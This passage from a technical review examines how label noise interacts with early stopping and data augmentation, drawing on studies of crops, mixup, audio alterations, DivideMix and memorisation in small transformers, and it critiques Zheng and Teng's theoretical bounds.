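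Stopping training at the first minimum of test error isn't always best. Nakkiran and colleagues found that training needs to stop early for medium-sized networks, because their error falls and then rises. In larger networks the error can fall a second time, a pattern called double descent, and in some runs with 10% wrong labels it ended below the first minimum. However, they report that many double-descent effects disappear when training stops at the best moment. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests this may be why studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size generally show no peak in error.

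A team can find the stopping point by tracking accuracy on held-out examples. With symmetric noise, this works even if some of the held-out labels are wrong. With ten classes and a 40% error rate, a correct prediction matches the recorded label 60% of the time, and an incorrect one about 4.4% of the time. A network with a true accuracy of 90% would score about 54%, and one with 80% about 49%. Both scores are too low, but the more accurate network still scores higher. The method fails when errors follow a pattern, as with the sweaters, because predictions that repeat those errors then count as correct.

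Held-out accuracy is also misleading if the held-out set contains altered copies of training images. Zhang and colleagues' networks applied memorised labels to new versions of the same photograph, so if a team augments its images before splitting the data, memorisation will raise the held-out accuracy. Splitting the original images first avoids this.

### Does the same order hold in language models?

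Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, from scratch on 40,000 four-digit addition sums, 5% of which had wrong answers. The team scored the first digit of each answer. By step 4,000 the model gave the correct digit for nearly all the mislabelled sums, although it had been trained only on wrong answers to them. After about step 5,000 it began to switch to the wrong digits. By the end of training it had memorised almost all the wrong answers and still solved new sums almost perfectly.

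The model also still calculated the correct answer internally. When Du and colleagues decoded the third of its four layers, they found the correct digit for about half of the mislabelled sums and the wrong digit for about 10%. At the final layer, the figures were roughly 0% and 100%. At this low error rate, the model memorised errors by calculating the correct answer and then changing it to the wrong one late in the network.

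Networks can also fit wrong labels before correct ones. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a sum by 113. The networks fitted the wrong labels slightly faster than the correct ones from the first epochs, and so did a three-layer network on MNIST. Liu and Lu point to full-batch training, in which every step uses the whole dataset and a wrong label can affect the network's weights more than a correct one. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues' proof for linear classifiers also assumes full-batch training, yet it shows correct labels being fitted first.

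Even so, the networks had learned the rule. When 80% of the labels were wrong, Liu and Lu recovered near-perfect test accuracy by keeping only the strongest repeating pattern in each neuron's weights. Early stopping would be a poor way to recover the rule if networks learn the wrong labels first.

A pretrained model starts with useful features, so it might find the correct pattern even sooner. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Tänzer and colleagues of BERT, an earlier language model, fine-tuned on partly wrong labels to find names in text. Training went through a fitting phase, a settling phase and then a memorisation phase. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) reports a similar pattern in small text classifiers, where correctly labelled examples have lower losses than mislabelled ones but the difference shrinks during training. Du and colleagues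 cite work by Kang and colleagues (2024) that also found a distinct phase before memorisation in large language models.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* compares models after fine-tuning. The researchers flipped the labels of positive and negative reviews and fine-tuned three language models on these reviews.

| Model | Clean labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
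| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 91.33% | 90.72% | 88.82% | 75.51% |
| Qwen2, 0.5 billion | 94.41% | 90.71% | 81.62% | 57.72% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 94.12% | 91.62% | 95.12% | 85.13% |

Pretraining protected the models well when 20% of labels were flipped but much less at 40%, where Qwen2 came close to the 50% expected from guessing. Llama-2 scored higher with 30% of labels flipped than with clean labels, which suggests that differences of a few points may be due to chance. Misspelling words in the reviews instead of flipping labels left all three models within about half a point of their clean scores.

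The method of fine-tuning may matter too. The same paper cites a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues, which found that training only a small number of added parameters, as LoRA does, resists wrong labels better than full fine-tuning because it leaves less capacity to memorise. Yet Qwen2, fine-tuned with a version of LoRA, lost far more accuracy than GPT-2, whose parameters were all trainable. The models differ in too many other ways for this to refute Kim and colleagues. The final scores also don't show whether Qwen2 predicted the true labels earlier in training. To find out, researchers would need to check its answers to the mislabelled reviews at intervals during fine-tuning, as Du and colleagues did for their sums.

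## When does augmentation make labels less accurate?

Augmentation makes labels less accurate when altering an example changes its correct label but the altered copy keeps the old one. Unlike annotators' mistakes, which are in the dataset before augmentation, these errors can appear even if every original label is correct.

### Crops that remove the object

The standard augmentation for ImageNet takes a random crop of each photograph, covering between 8% and 100% of its area, and resizes it. A small crop from a photograph labelled "ox" may show only the barn behind the animal, but the network still trains on it with the label "ox".

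*Re-labeling ImageNet* (Yun, Oh and colleagues, 2021) measured how often random crops miss the labelled object. It took 100 crops from each of 50,000 photographs and compared them with boxes drawn around the labelled objects. In 8% of crops, no part of the box remained. Overlap, the area shared by crop and box divided by the total area they cover, was above one half in only 23.5% of crops. Low overlap does not always make the label wrong, because a close-up of an ox's head still shows an ox but overlaps little with a box around the whole animal.

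Yun and colleagues then gave each crop its own label. They used a stronger classifier, trained on extra data, to score every region of each photograph for all 1,000 classes. They then averaged the scores within each crop and converted them to probabilities to produce a soft label. A ResNet-50 trained on these labels reached 78.9% accuracy, compared with 77.5% on the original ones. When the same classifier supplied just one label per photograph, accuracy stayed at 77.5%, so the gain came from matching labels to crops and allowing several classes per picture. Either change alone gave most of the gain (78.4% and 78.5%, respectively). Labels from a much weaker classifier, however, reduced accuracy to 76.1%.

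### Crops that change a judgement

Cropping can make a subjective label inaccurate even if the object stays in the picture. Suppose viewers rate a photograph of a lone tree at the edge of a wide, empty field 7 out of 10 on average. A crop that centres the tree and cuts away the field might average only 5. Training on the crop with the original label of 7 teaches the model that composition doesn't matter.

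Now suppose the dataset also contains an equal number of uncropped photographs with similarly dull compositions, which viewers actually rated 5. If the model cannot tell the two groups apart, squared-error training leads it to predict 6 for both. That is one point too high, and collecting ten times as many photographs of each kind won't correct it, whereas independent rating errors with mean zero average out as a dataset grows.

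Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) prove more generally, in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, that if an alteration changes the true answer for some inputs, a model flexible enough to fit every copied label must be wrong on the altered versions of those inputs.

An alteration can also change how much people disagree without changing the majority's answer. If 90% of people find a photograph beautiful but only 60% find a cropped version beautiful, the label "beautiful" still matches the majority, but a soft label of 90% copied from the original is wrong for the crop.

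### Pitch and the emotion people hear

In *Best Practices for Noise-Based Augmentation to Improve the Performance of Emotion Recognition*, Jaiswal and Mower Provost (2021) tested whether common audio alterations preserve a subjective label. They made ten altered versions of each of 900 clips from IEMOCAP, a set of emotional conversations recorded by ten actors. Three online workers compared each altered clip with its original and judged whether activation (how calm or excited the speaker sounds) and valence (how negative or positive the speaker sounds) had stayed the same. The table shows how often a majority heard a difference.

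| Alteration | Activation changed | Valence changed |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch lowered | 29% | 10% |
| Pitch raised | 22% | 7% |
| Whole clip sped up or slowed down | 13% and 28% | 3% and 6% |
| Crying added at the end | 20% | 22% |
| Laughter added at the end | 16% | 17% |
| "Uh" or "umm" inserted with long pauses | 10% | 6% |

Background sounds such as rain, coughing or a ticking clock rarely changed the emotion people heard, even when the sounds were loud. Workers answered the same question about both kinds of alteration, so careless answers are unlikely to explain the higher figures.

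Speakers usually sounded more excited at a higher pitch and less excited at a lower one. If low-pitched copies keep their original activation labels, those labels will tend to be too high, and the errors won't cancel out because they tend to go in the same direction.

A training set's error rates would differ from these percentages. Jaiswal and Mower Provost sort activation into low, medium and high, so a clip can sound slightly different and still belong in the same group. But they counted a change only if at least two of the three workers heard it, which misses smaller shifts in opinion.

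Alterations that leave the emotion unchanged can be very useful for training. Adding a room's echo rarely affected listeners' judgments of emotion, but it reduced a network's average recall for activation from 67% to about 31%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Training on augmented recordings reduced the drop to 5 points.

### Why a blended input may not deserve a blended label

Mixup changes the label as well as the input. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond*, give the formula:

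x̂ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ŷ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are two inputs, yᵢ and yⱼ are their labels, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The formula assumes that the correct label changes linearly from one input to the other.

Mixup labels a blend of two inputs with the weighted average of their labels, but ratings often don't change linearly between inputs. Suppose viewers rate a photograph's exposure at 8 − 1.5x², where x is 0 for a well-exposed picture, −2 for a far too dark one and +2 for a far too bright one. The dark and bright versions each get a 2. An even blend of the two has normal exposure and would be rated 8, but mixup labels it 2. For a blend with weights λ and 1 − λ on inputs xᵢ and xⱼ, the label in this example is too low by 1.5λ(1 − λ)(xᵢ − xⱼ)². The error is largest for even blends and grows with the square of the distance between the two inputs.

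In classification, a blend of two inputs can look like a third class. A faint 2 laid over a faint 5 may resemble an 8, but mixup labels it half 2 and half 5. Researchers call this manifold intrusion. Jin and colleagues describe two remedies. AdaMixup learns which mixing proportions are reliable, and Local Mixup gives less weight to blends of inputs that are far apart.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Over-Training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*, derive a minimum for the label noise that mixup creates. Suppose the correct split for a blended input is 90:10 between two classes, but mixup assigns 70:30. If someone draws one label at random from each split, the two labels must differ at least 20% of the time. The published theorem applies this minimum to the most likely class under each split, but the minimum can fail there. In this example, both splits favour the same class, so the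 most likely labels differ 0% of the time, which is below the 20% minimum.

Many blends have no obvious correct label. A transparent ship in front of a transparent truck, for example, doesn't occur outside a training set, and a 70:30 label may be as reasonable as any other. Inaccurate labels are easier to identify when the blend resembles a real input with a known answer, as with the exposures.

### Why long training with mixup can raise the error

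Liu, Wang and colleagues found that test error can fall and then rise during mixup training, even with standard, uncorrupted datasets. They saw this U-shaped curve on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

| Dataset | Share of training images | Network | Crops and mirroring | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% and 30% | ResNet-18 | No | 1,600 epochs |
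| CIFAR-100 | 100% | ResNet-34 | No | 1,600 epochs |
| SVHN | 100% and 30% | ResNet-18 | No | 1,000 epochs |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | ResNet-18 | Yes | 7,000 epochs |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | ResNet-34 | Yes | 7,000 epochs |

On the full CIFAR-10 set, accuracy with mixup began to fall after about 200 epochs, although the training loss was still decreasing. Accuracy with ordinary training did not fall, but mixup was more accurate for about the first 400 epochs. On the full SVHN set, accuracy also fell with ordinary training, so mixup may not explain the whole decline there.

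The turning point came earlier with fewer images and much later when the images were cropped and mirrored. Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest that these changes act like additional clean data. Augmentation causes a similar delay when networks memorise annotators' errors.

The turning point is hard to detect from the training loss. When mixup draws λ evenly between 0 and 1, the uncertainty in a label blended from two classes adds 0.5 to the loss on average, even if the network predicts the label exactly. In a balanced ten-class dataset, nine pairs in ten combine different classes, so the average loss cannot fall below 0.45. A network trained towards that minimum also fits mixup's label errors.

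To explain the U shape, Liu, Wang and colleagues analyse a random-feature model, which passes inputs through a fixed transformation and learns only the weights of a final sum. For a single direction of the weights, the gap between the learned weight θₜ and the correct one θ* after time t is

θₜ − θ* = (θ₀ − θ*)e^(−rt) + θ_noise(1 − e^(−rt)).

Here θ₀ is the starting weight, r is the speed of learning in that direction, and θ_noise is the shift that mixup's label errors cause. The first term shrinks as the model learns the correct pattern, and the second grows as the model fits the errors.

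Suppose the weight starts at 0, the correct value is 1 and θ_noise is 0.3. The weight rises towards 1.3 and passes 1 on the way, so the error falls to zero and then grows again, in a U shape. If θ_noise is −0.3, the weight rises towards 0.7 and never reaches 1, so the error only falls. The published upper bound is U-shaped in both cases because it adds the squares of the two terms, which removes their signs. The analysis therefore shows how a U-shaped error can arise, but doesn't show that it always does.

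A small simulation supports the explanation. As a network trained on blends of 20 examples, its test error fell and then rose. The rise began earlier when λ was fixed at 0.5, the value at which blended labels are least accurate. Mixup still outperformed ordinary training in this simulation.

On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, switching from mixup to ordinary training at the right time avoided the decline. If the switch came too early, mixup might not help, and if it came too late, the network might already have memorised the label errors.

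### Which classes lose accuracy on ImageNet

Augmentation can raise average accuracy while making a model much worse at particular classes. Balestriero and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with progressively stronger cropping, from the whole image to crops as small as 8% of its area, and averaged the results over 20 runs. Overall accuracy rose, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%.

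They also tested whether crops had improved accuracy in each of the 1,000 classes. At 95% confidence, they could reject an improvement for 45 classes (4.5%), but chance alone can produce up to 50 false rejections on average, so this result is weak evidence on its own. At 99% confidence, they rejected an improvement for 26 classes, when chance would produce at most ten on average.

The harm also depended on the network. At 95% confidence, augmentation harmed 1.0% of classes for a vision transformer and 0.1% for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design. The harm can carry over to other tasks. Pretraining with strong crops lowered accuracy on one class of iNaturalist, a dataset of plant and animal photographs, from 70% to 30%.

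Changed labels cannot explain all such losses, because weight decay also reduced accuracy on some classes. Weight decay penalises large weights and alters neither inputs nor labels. For 30.3% of classes, the same test rejected the hypothesis that weight decay improved ResNet-50's accuracy.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the detrimental class-level effects of data augmentation*, repeated the comparison with newer, better test labels. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, even if the photograph shows several objects or fits two class names equally well. The newer labels, which human annotators checked, list every plausible class, and a prediction counts as correct if it matches any of them.

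Much of the harm disappeared on the new labels. With the strongest crops, 83 classes lost more than four percentage points of accuracy on the original labels, compared with 37 on the new ones. The 50 classes with the largest losses on the original labels lost an average of five points on those labels, but only one point on the new ones. For "barn spider", accuracy on the new labels was highest with the strongest crops.

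Kirichenko and colleagues sorted the most common confusions among the worst-affected classes into four groups. They left out animals, whose labels are known to be especially unreliable.

| Type of confusion | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Similar but distinct objects | Frying pan and wok | 53% |
| Different objects that often appear together | Academic gown and mortarboard | 21% |
| Two names for nearly the same thing | Sunglass and sunglasses | 16% |
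| Unrelated objects | Bath towel and pillow | 10% |

Overlapping labels explain much of the reported loss of accuracy from stronger crops. For "sunglass" and "sunglasses", stronger crops mainly changed which of two acceptable names the network predicted. But stronger crops also caused some real errors, such as confusing woks with frying pans.

Other methods affect classes unevenly too. Kirichenko and colleagues saw similar confusions with colour changes and mixup. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) examines the problem for mixup and related methods.

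### Changing the augmentation for some classes

Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping photographs from the classes that cropping harmed, but this did not solve the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues explain why, using the classes "car" and "wheel" as an example. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but keeps the label "car", so the network learns to call wheels cars. Leaving the wheel photographs uncropped does not remove these mislabelled crops, which come from the car photographs. It may even make matters worse, because nearly all the remaining close-ups of wheels then have the label "car".

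Kirichenko and colleagues instead adjusted the crop strength for classes that the network had begun to predict too often, such as "car". For each class, they chose the strength that gave the fewest total errors, which for "car" means missed cars plus other things mistaken for cars. The table compares the strategies' accuracy in per cent.

| Crops during training | All 1,000 classes | 50 affected classes | Other 950 classes |
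|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.79 | 53.93 | 77.99 |
| Mild for every class | 74.65 | 59.11 | 75.47 |
| Strong, but none for the affected classes | 76.11 | 43.02 | 77.85 |
| Strong, but adjusted for 10 over-predicted classes | 76.70 | 54.99 | 77.84 |
| Strong, but adjusted for 50 over-predicted classes | 76.68 | 56.34 | 77.75 |

Removing crops from the affected classes lowered their accuracy by almost 11 percentage points. Adjusting the crops for 50 over-predicted classes raised accuracy on the affected classes by 2.4 points and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.1 points. In a vision transformer, adjusting the crops for only ten classes raised accuracy on the affected classes from 52.28% to 55.49%.

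Using mild crops for every class still helped the affected classes most, but it lowered overall accuracy by about two points. The gains from adjustment may also be slightly overstated, because the same validation images were used to choose the crops and to compute the final scores. Choosing the crops also takes a lot of computation, since it requires training networks at several crop strengths.

### Zheng and Teng's limit on label noise

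Zheng and Teng argue that augmentation lowers the tolerance for wrong labels, and they intend the argument to hold for any alteration. In their model, each true label y becomes a recorded label ỹ with probabilities that can depend on both the input and the class, so the model covers symmetric, asymmetric and instance-dependent noise. Augmentation then replaces each input x with a randomly altered copy x′, which keeps the recorded label. A second version of the model also changes the label, as mixup does.

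Their main result is that training can tolerate a share η of wrong labels if

η < (ε − σΔx)/(σΔy).

Here ε is the largest acceptable excess loss, Δx is the average distance between an input and its copy, and Δy is the average distance between the recorded and true labels. The factor σ is the most that the loss can change per unit of distance. Without augmentation, Δx is zero.

The formula adds two worst cases. Wrong labels can raise the average loss by at most ησΔy, and moving the inputs can raise it by at most σΔx. After enough training steps, other optimisation errors become negligible. Requiring the total to stay below ε then gives the upper limit on η.

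If the copies are so far from their originals that σΔx exceeds ε, the limit is negative, and there is no guarantee even with perfect labels. But the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a model may learn well without meeting it. For example, a network that gives every photograph and its mirror image the same output has the same loss on both, no matter how many pixels differ.

The proof also has a gap. By definition, σ limits how fast the loss changes with the prediction, but the proof uses it to limit how fast the loss changes with the input. That works only if the network's predictions also change slowly enough with its inputs, which the theorem does not assume.

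### Does augmentation amplify uncertainty?

A looser upper bound on error does not show that the error is larger. Zheng and Teng call augmentation an "uncertainty amplifier" because their upper bounds on error become looser when they include it. They remark that one of their later bounds doesn't indicate which risk is larger, but still conclude that the risks of augmentation may outweigh its benefits.

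Their bounds also don't account for augmentation reducing variance, which was its whole benefit in the linear regression example. The tolerance formula uses the average loss over the whole population, so it leaves out overfitting from having few examples. A later pair of bounds allows for a sample of n examples, but includes the same sampling term with and without augmentation, 4M√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where M is the largest possible loss and δ is the chance that the bound fails.

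Zheng and Teng also propose conditions for deciding whether augmentation increases or reduces the effect of wrong labels. Their Theorem 19 applies to any model h whose outputs lie between 0 and v. It implies that augmentation does not reduce the effect if

d(h, h*_DA) − d(h, h*) ≥ K.

Here h* is the best model for the noisy labels without augmentation, and h*_DA is the best model with it. The average gap between two models' outputs is d, measured on the copies for h*_DA and on the originals for h*. The threshold K is the sum of h's average output on the originals, its average output on the copies, and 2v.

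No useful model can meet this condition. Two outputs between 0 and v differ by at most v, so the left side is at most v, but K is at least 2v. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, v is 1, so the left side is at most 1 but would have to reach at least 2. The matching condition for a reduced effect swaps the two distances but keeps the same threshold, so no useful model can meet it either.

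In Section 5, Zheng and Teng acknowledge that these conditions are loose and leave tighter ones to future work. They explain that K replaces two distances to models trained on correct labels, which are unavailable in practice. Each distance is at most v, but using that simpler limit still gives a threshold of 2v. A workable test would therefore need some information about the correct labels.

Another condition, in Theorem 18, compares the average movement of the inputs with a margin r, the distance beyond which predictions become wrong. By Markov's inequality, the share of inputs that move at least as far as r is at most the average movement divided by r. The proof then uses this upper bound as a lower bound. If every input moves by 0.5 and r is 1, no input crosses the margin, but the proof implies that at least half do. Zheng and Teng rely on the same ratio when they advise against penalising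 a model for giving different outputs for an input and its copy. But in linear regression with label-preserving copies, that penalty did at least as well as ordinary augmentation.

The paper is most critical of augmentation when the training data come from several sources, such as different hospitals, and the model must work at a new one. It proves that augmentation makes the sources more alike, then argues that this makes learning harder. For 16 almost identical hospitals, its Theorem 31 implies that any model must differ noticeably from a hospital's own best model in at least 75% of cases. But if the hospitals are almost identical, one model can suit them all. The bound comes from Fano's inequality, which describes how hard it is to tell which source the data came from. Predicting a patient's diagnosis is a different task, and it may become easier when differences between hospitals disappear.

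Zheng and Teng ran no experiments, which they list as a limitation. They rely on Pereira and colleagues, who trained networks on the same wrong labels with different augmentations and compared the networks' accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

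## How much has augmentation helped image classifiers trained on wrong labels?

On CIFAR-10, augmentation has raised the accuracy of networks trained from scratch on random label errors by roughly 10 to 25 percentage points. On Clothing1M, where the label errors occurred naturally, it has changed accuracy by less than three points in either direction. The two sets of experiments also used different networks and starting weights, so the type of error may explain only part of the difference.

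### Ordinary training on artificial errors

Pereira and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with artificial label errors. For each kind of noise, they compared training on unaltered images with training on images altered by each of 30 augmentations or combinations of augmentations. They report the best test accuracy at any epoch and the test accuracy at the end of training. The best accuracy is somewhat optimistic because the epoch is chosen using the test images. The final accuracy is the result of training without early stopping.

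The table gives the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, and the final accuracy at the highest noise rate.

| Alterations during training | Best, 20% symmetric | Best, 50% symmetric | Best, 80% symmetric | Final, 80% symmetric | Best, 40% asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.60 | 62.96 | 41.50 | 18.25 | 70.30 |
| Random crop | 82.00 | 76.04 | 58.66 | 27.28 | 81.48 |
| AutoAugment | 77.52 | 67.87 | 46.71 | 19.62 | 75.46 |
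| Random crop, mixup and AutoAugment | 85.70 | 80.35 | 65.08 | 60.77 | 82.91 |
| All basic alterations at once | 64.71 | 51.08 | 10.52 | 10.00 | 61.46 |

In experiments by Pereira and colleagues, random crops raised the best accuracy by 9.4 points at 20% symmetric noise, 13.1 points at 50% and 17.2 points at 80%. Some of this is the ordinary benefit of augmentation, which cut Krizhevsky's test error by seven points on correct labels. Pereira and colleagues did not train on correct labels, so their results cannot separate this benefit from any protection against wrong labels. The gain grew with the noise rate, which suggests that augmentation does limit the damage from wrong labels, but a lower starting accuracy also leaves more room for improvement.

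Augmentation did not replace early stopping. At 80% label noise, a network trained to the end on cropped images scored 27.28%, while a network trained without augmentation reached 41.50% at its best epoch. Combining crops with mixup and AutoAugment removed most of the decline late in training, at least within 200 epochs.

Adding more alterations sometimes reduced accuracy. When Pereira and colleagues applied all the basic ones together, including rotation, shear and inverted colours, accuracy at 80% label noise fell to the level of guessing. The combined changes probably distorted the objects too much for the network to recognise them.

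Their largest reported gain, 177.84%, is relative. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 80% label noise rose from about 8% to 23%, so the better network still misclassified more than three quarters of the test images.

### Did augmentation mostly lower accuracy?

Of the 240 augmented CIFAR results with ordinary training, 226 have a higher best accuracy than the matching run without augmentation, and 216 have a higher final accuracy. These results contradict Zheng and Teng's statement that augmentation methods do not always improve performance and that "in most cases, they degrade it". Eight of the 14 falls in best accuracy come from applying all the basic alterations at once. The other six, none larger than one point, come from posterising, which reduces the number of colours, and solarising, which inverts bright pixels.

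The results on MNIST digits support their statement more strongly. At 20% noise, 12 of the 13 methods tested on their own raised the best accuracy, but 12 of the 13 lowered the final accuracy. For example, rotation raised the best accuracy from 98.31% to 99.22% but lowered the final accuracy from 96.70% to 91.90%. The exception was random crop, which raised the final accuracy from 96.70% to 99.08%. Every combination that included random crop also raised it.

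This may be because a network that has memorised a wrong label for many rotations of a digit applies that label to more of the test images that resemble the digit. Random crops may have delayed memorisation beyond the 100 epochs of training. The published scores cannot confirm either explanation, because they do not show how well each network fitted its wrong labels.

Zheng and Teng also find the gains at 80% noise surprising, since they expect learning to succeed only when fewer than half of the labels are wrong. That limit applies when there are two classes. Pereira and colleagues drew the replacement labels from all ten classes, including the true one, so at "80% noise" about 28% of the labels were correct and each wrong class accounted for only about 8%.

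### How DivideMix decides which labels to trust

*DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) trains two networks side by side and uses them to replace labels that look wrong.

1. Both networks warm up on all the recorded labels, for ten epochs on CIFAR-10 and 30 on CIFAR-100. By then they have learned many correct patterns but have memorised few errors.
2. At the start of each later epoch, each network computes its loss on every training image. The program fits two overlapping bell curves to these losses and calculates the probability w that an image belongs to the curve with the lower mean. A high w suggests a correct label.
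3. Images with w of at least 0.5 keep their labels for now, and the rest lose them. Each network trains on the division that the *other* network produced, so that it does not simply confirm its own mistakes.
4. For an image that keeps its label y, the program averages the network's predictions p over two altered copies and trains on the blend wy + (1 − w)p. For an image without a label, it averages the predictions of both networks over two copies.
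5. The program sharpens these new labels by squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1. It then applies mixup and trains on the result.

Suppose the networks give a ship labeled "truck" an average probability of 0.8 for "ship" and 0.2 for "truck". If w is 0.1, the program discards the recorded label and sharpens the prediction to 0.94 for "ship" and 0.06 for "truck", which corrects the error. If the program wrongly sets w at 0.6, it blends the recorded label with the prediction, giving 0.32 for "ship" and 0.68 for "truck". Sharpening turns these into 0.18 and 0.82, which reinforces the error.

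DivideMix raised the best CIFAR-10 accuracy from 62.9% with ordinary training to 93.2% at 80% symmetric noise, and from 42.7% to 76.0% at 90%. As in Pereira and colleagues' experiments, the replacement labels could include the true class, so at "90% noise" about 19% of the labels were correct and each wrong class accounted for 9%.

With asymmetric noise, the networks quickly became confident in the wrong labels during the warm-up. Most images then had a loss near zero, which made it hard to separate correct labels from wrong ones by fitting bell curves to the losses. Li and colleagues therefore added a penalty for confident predictions during the warm-up. With this penalty, DivideMix reached 93.4% accuracy at 40% asymmetric noise, compared with 85.0% for ordinary training.

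### Weak alterations for judging, strong ones for learning

DivideMix uses augmented images both to judge labels and to learn, so an augmentation can help one task and harm the other. *Augmentation Strategies for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Nishi, Ding and colleagues, 2021) separated the two tasks. Its weak augmentation consists of random crops and mirroring, and its strong augmentation adds AutoAugment.

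The table shows their results for DivideMix on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

| Augmentation within DivideMix | Best, 20% noise | Best, 90% noise | Final, 90% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.94 | 27.58 | 23.92 |
| Weak, offline (dataset doubled before training) | 90.86 | 31.22 | 10.00 |
| Weak, online | 96.10 | 76.00 | 75.40 |
| Strong, online | 96.54 | 70.47 | 70.22 |
| Weak for judging, strong for learning | 96.33 | 91.88 | 91.76 |

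Doubling the dataset with augmented copies before training helped little at 90% label noise. Final accuracy was no better than guessing, probably because a fixed set of copies is easy to memorise.

Strong online augmentation was slightly better than weak at 20% noise but worse at 90%. This is probably because the sorting step depends on a clear gap between the losses of correct and wrong labels. Suppose that, early in training, a network gives a lightly cropped ship a probability of 0.30 for "ship" and 0.078 for each of the nine other classes. The loss is 1.20 if the label is "ship" and 2.55 if the label is wrong. After a rotation and a colour change, the network may give only 0.15 to "ship" and 0.094 to each other class. The losses are then 1.90 and 2.36, so the gap shrinks from 1.35 to 0.46. Since losses also vary from one photograph to another, many correct and wrong labels then have similar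 losses.

As Nishi and colleagues applied strong augmentation to more of the batches, the losses after 20 epochs tended to rise for correctly labelled images and fall for mislabelled ones, so the two groups overlapped more. To avoid this, they compute the losses and new labels on weakly altered copies, then train on strongly altered copies of the same images. This doubles the number of times each image passes through the network for a prediction.

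The strength of augmentation during warm-up was just as important. With the split method and 90% noise, accuracy was 91.9% after a weakly augmented warm-up and 35.3% after a strongly augmented one. At 80% noise, the results were almost the same (93.8% and 93.7%), and at 50% the strong warm-up was marginally better. The strong warm-up therefore failed only at 90% noise, a rate that few real datasets approach.

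AutoAugment's settings for CIFAR came from a search on 5,000 of the dataset's own images, which could have given the method an unfair advantage. RandAugment, which does not need these settings, still reached 89.6% at 90% noise. A more serious concern is that training may be unstable at this noise rate. Nishi and colleagues got only 36.05% accuracy when they used one set of weak copies for judging and another for learning, compared with the 76.00% that Li and colleagues had published for a single set. Such a large drop from a mild change suggests that training at 90% noise can either succeed or collapse, and repeated runs would be needed to show how often each happens.

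At 20% noise, where most methods already work, the benefit was much smaller. Strong augmentation raised the accuracy of ordinary training from 86.8% to 89.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 60.2% to 61.2% on CIFAR-100. The split method added 0.2 points to DivideMix on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on CIFAR-100.

### Augmentation compared with other standard methods

DivideMix and the split method held records on these benchmarks in 2020 and 2021. In *Unleashing the Potential of Regularization Strategies in Learning with Noisy Labels*, Kang, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether such elaborate methods were necessary. They used ordinary cross-entropy loss with three common additions.

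The first was a mixture of weak and strong augmentation. The second was a high learning rate, because large steps make individual wrong labels harder to memorise. The rate dropped suddenly to 1% of its value once the training loss stopped falling. The third was a running average of the network's weights, which preserves some of what the network learned before it began to memorise wrong labels.

They measured each addition on CIFAR-100 with 80% symmetric noise.

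| Additions to ordinary training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.76% |
| Augmentation | 36.82% |
| Weight averaging | 40.02% |
| Sudden drop in learning rate | 41.15% |
| Weight averaging and learning-rate drop | 44.14% |
| All three | 47.82% |

Augmentation alone gave the smallest gain of the three, at 5.1 points. It still added 3.7 points when combined with the other two, so it did more than duplicate their effect. Studies that compare augmentation with a poorly tuned baseline may credit it with gains that a better learning-rate schedule would also have produced.

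The combination of all three also helped with naturally occurring label errors. On Animal-10N, a set of animal photographs with about 8% wrong labels, it scored 88.31%, compared with 83.18% for ordinary training. On Clothing1M, it scored 73.75%, compared with 70.88%. The figures for ordinary training come from another paper, so differences in training may account for part of these gains.

### Small and uneven gains on Clothing1M

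The Clothing1M results that isolate the effect of augmentation come from Pereira and colleagues and from Nishi and colleagues. Some involve CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to the area each image covers.

| Method and added augmentation | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, with crop, CutMix and AutoAugment added | 70.30% | 71.85% | +1.55 |
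| DivideMix with mixup, AutoAugment added | 74.32% | 75.12% | +0.80 |
| DivideMix with CutMix, AutoAugment added | 72.63% | 69.95% | −2.68 |
| DivideMix, split method with weak warm-up | 74.76% | 74.72% | −0.04 |
| DivideMix, split method with strong warm-up | 74.76% | 75.11% | +0.35 |

Differences below one point could easily be due to chance. Kang and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.45 points for three runs of ordinary training on this dataset, and the difference between two single runs would vary more than that. The fall of 2.68 points is less likely to be due to chance. On CIFAR-10, adding AutoAugment to DivideMix with CutMix had raised the best accuracy at every noise level, for example from 92.00% to 94.39% at 80% noise. A policy chosen on artificial label errors may therefore lower accuracy on a real dataset.

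Nishi and colleagues take the benefit of the strong warm-up as a sign that Clothing1M has a noise rate below 80%. They give the rate as 61.54%, but this is probably the share of *correct* labels, since Wei and colleagues put the share of wrong labels at 38%.

Zheng and Teng have better evidence here for their claim that augmentation brought no significant improvement under "semantic" noise, their term for errors that depend on the image. But Clothing1M is the only dataset with such errors in Pereira and colleagues' study, and it differs from CIFAR in several other ways.

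### Are natural errors the reason?

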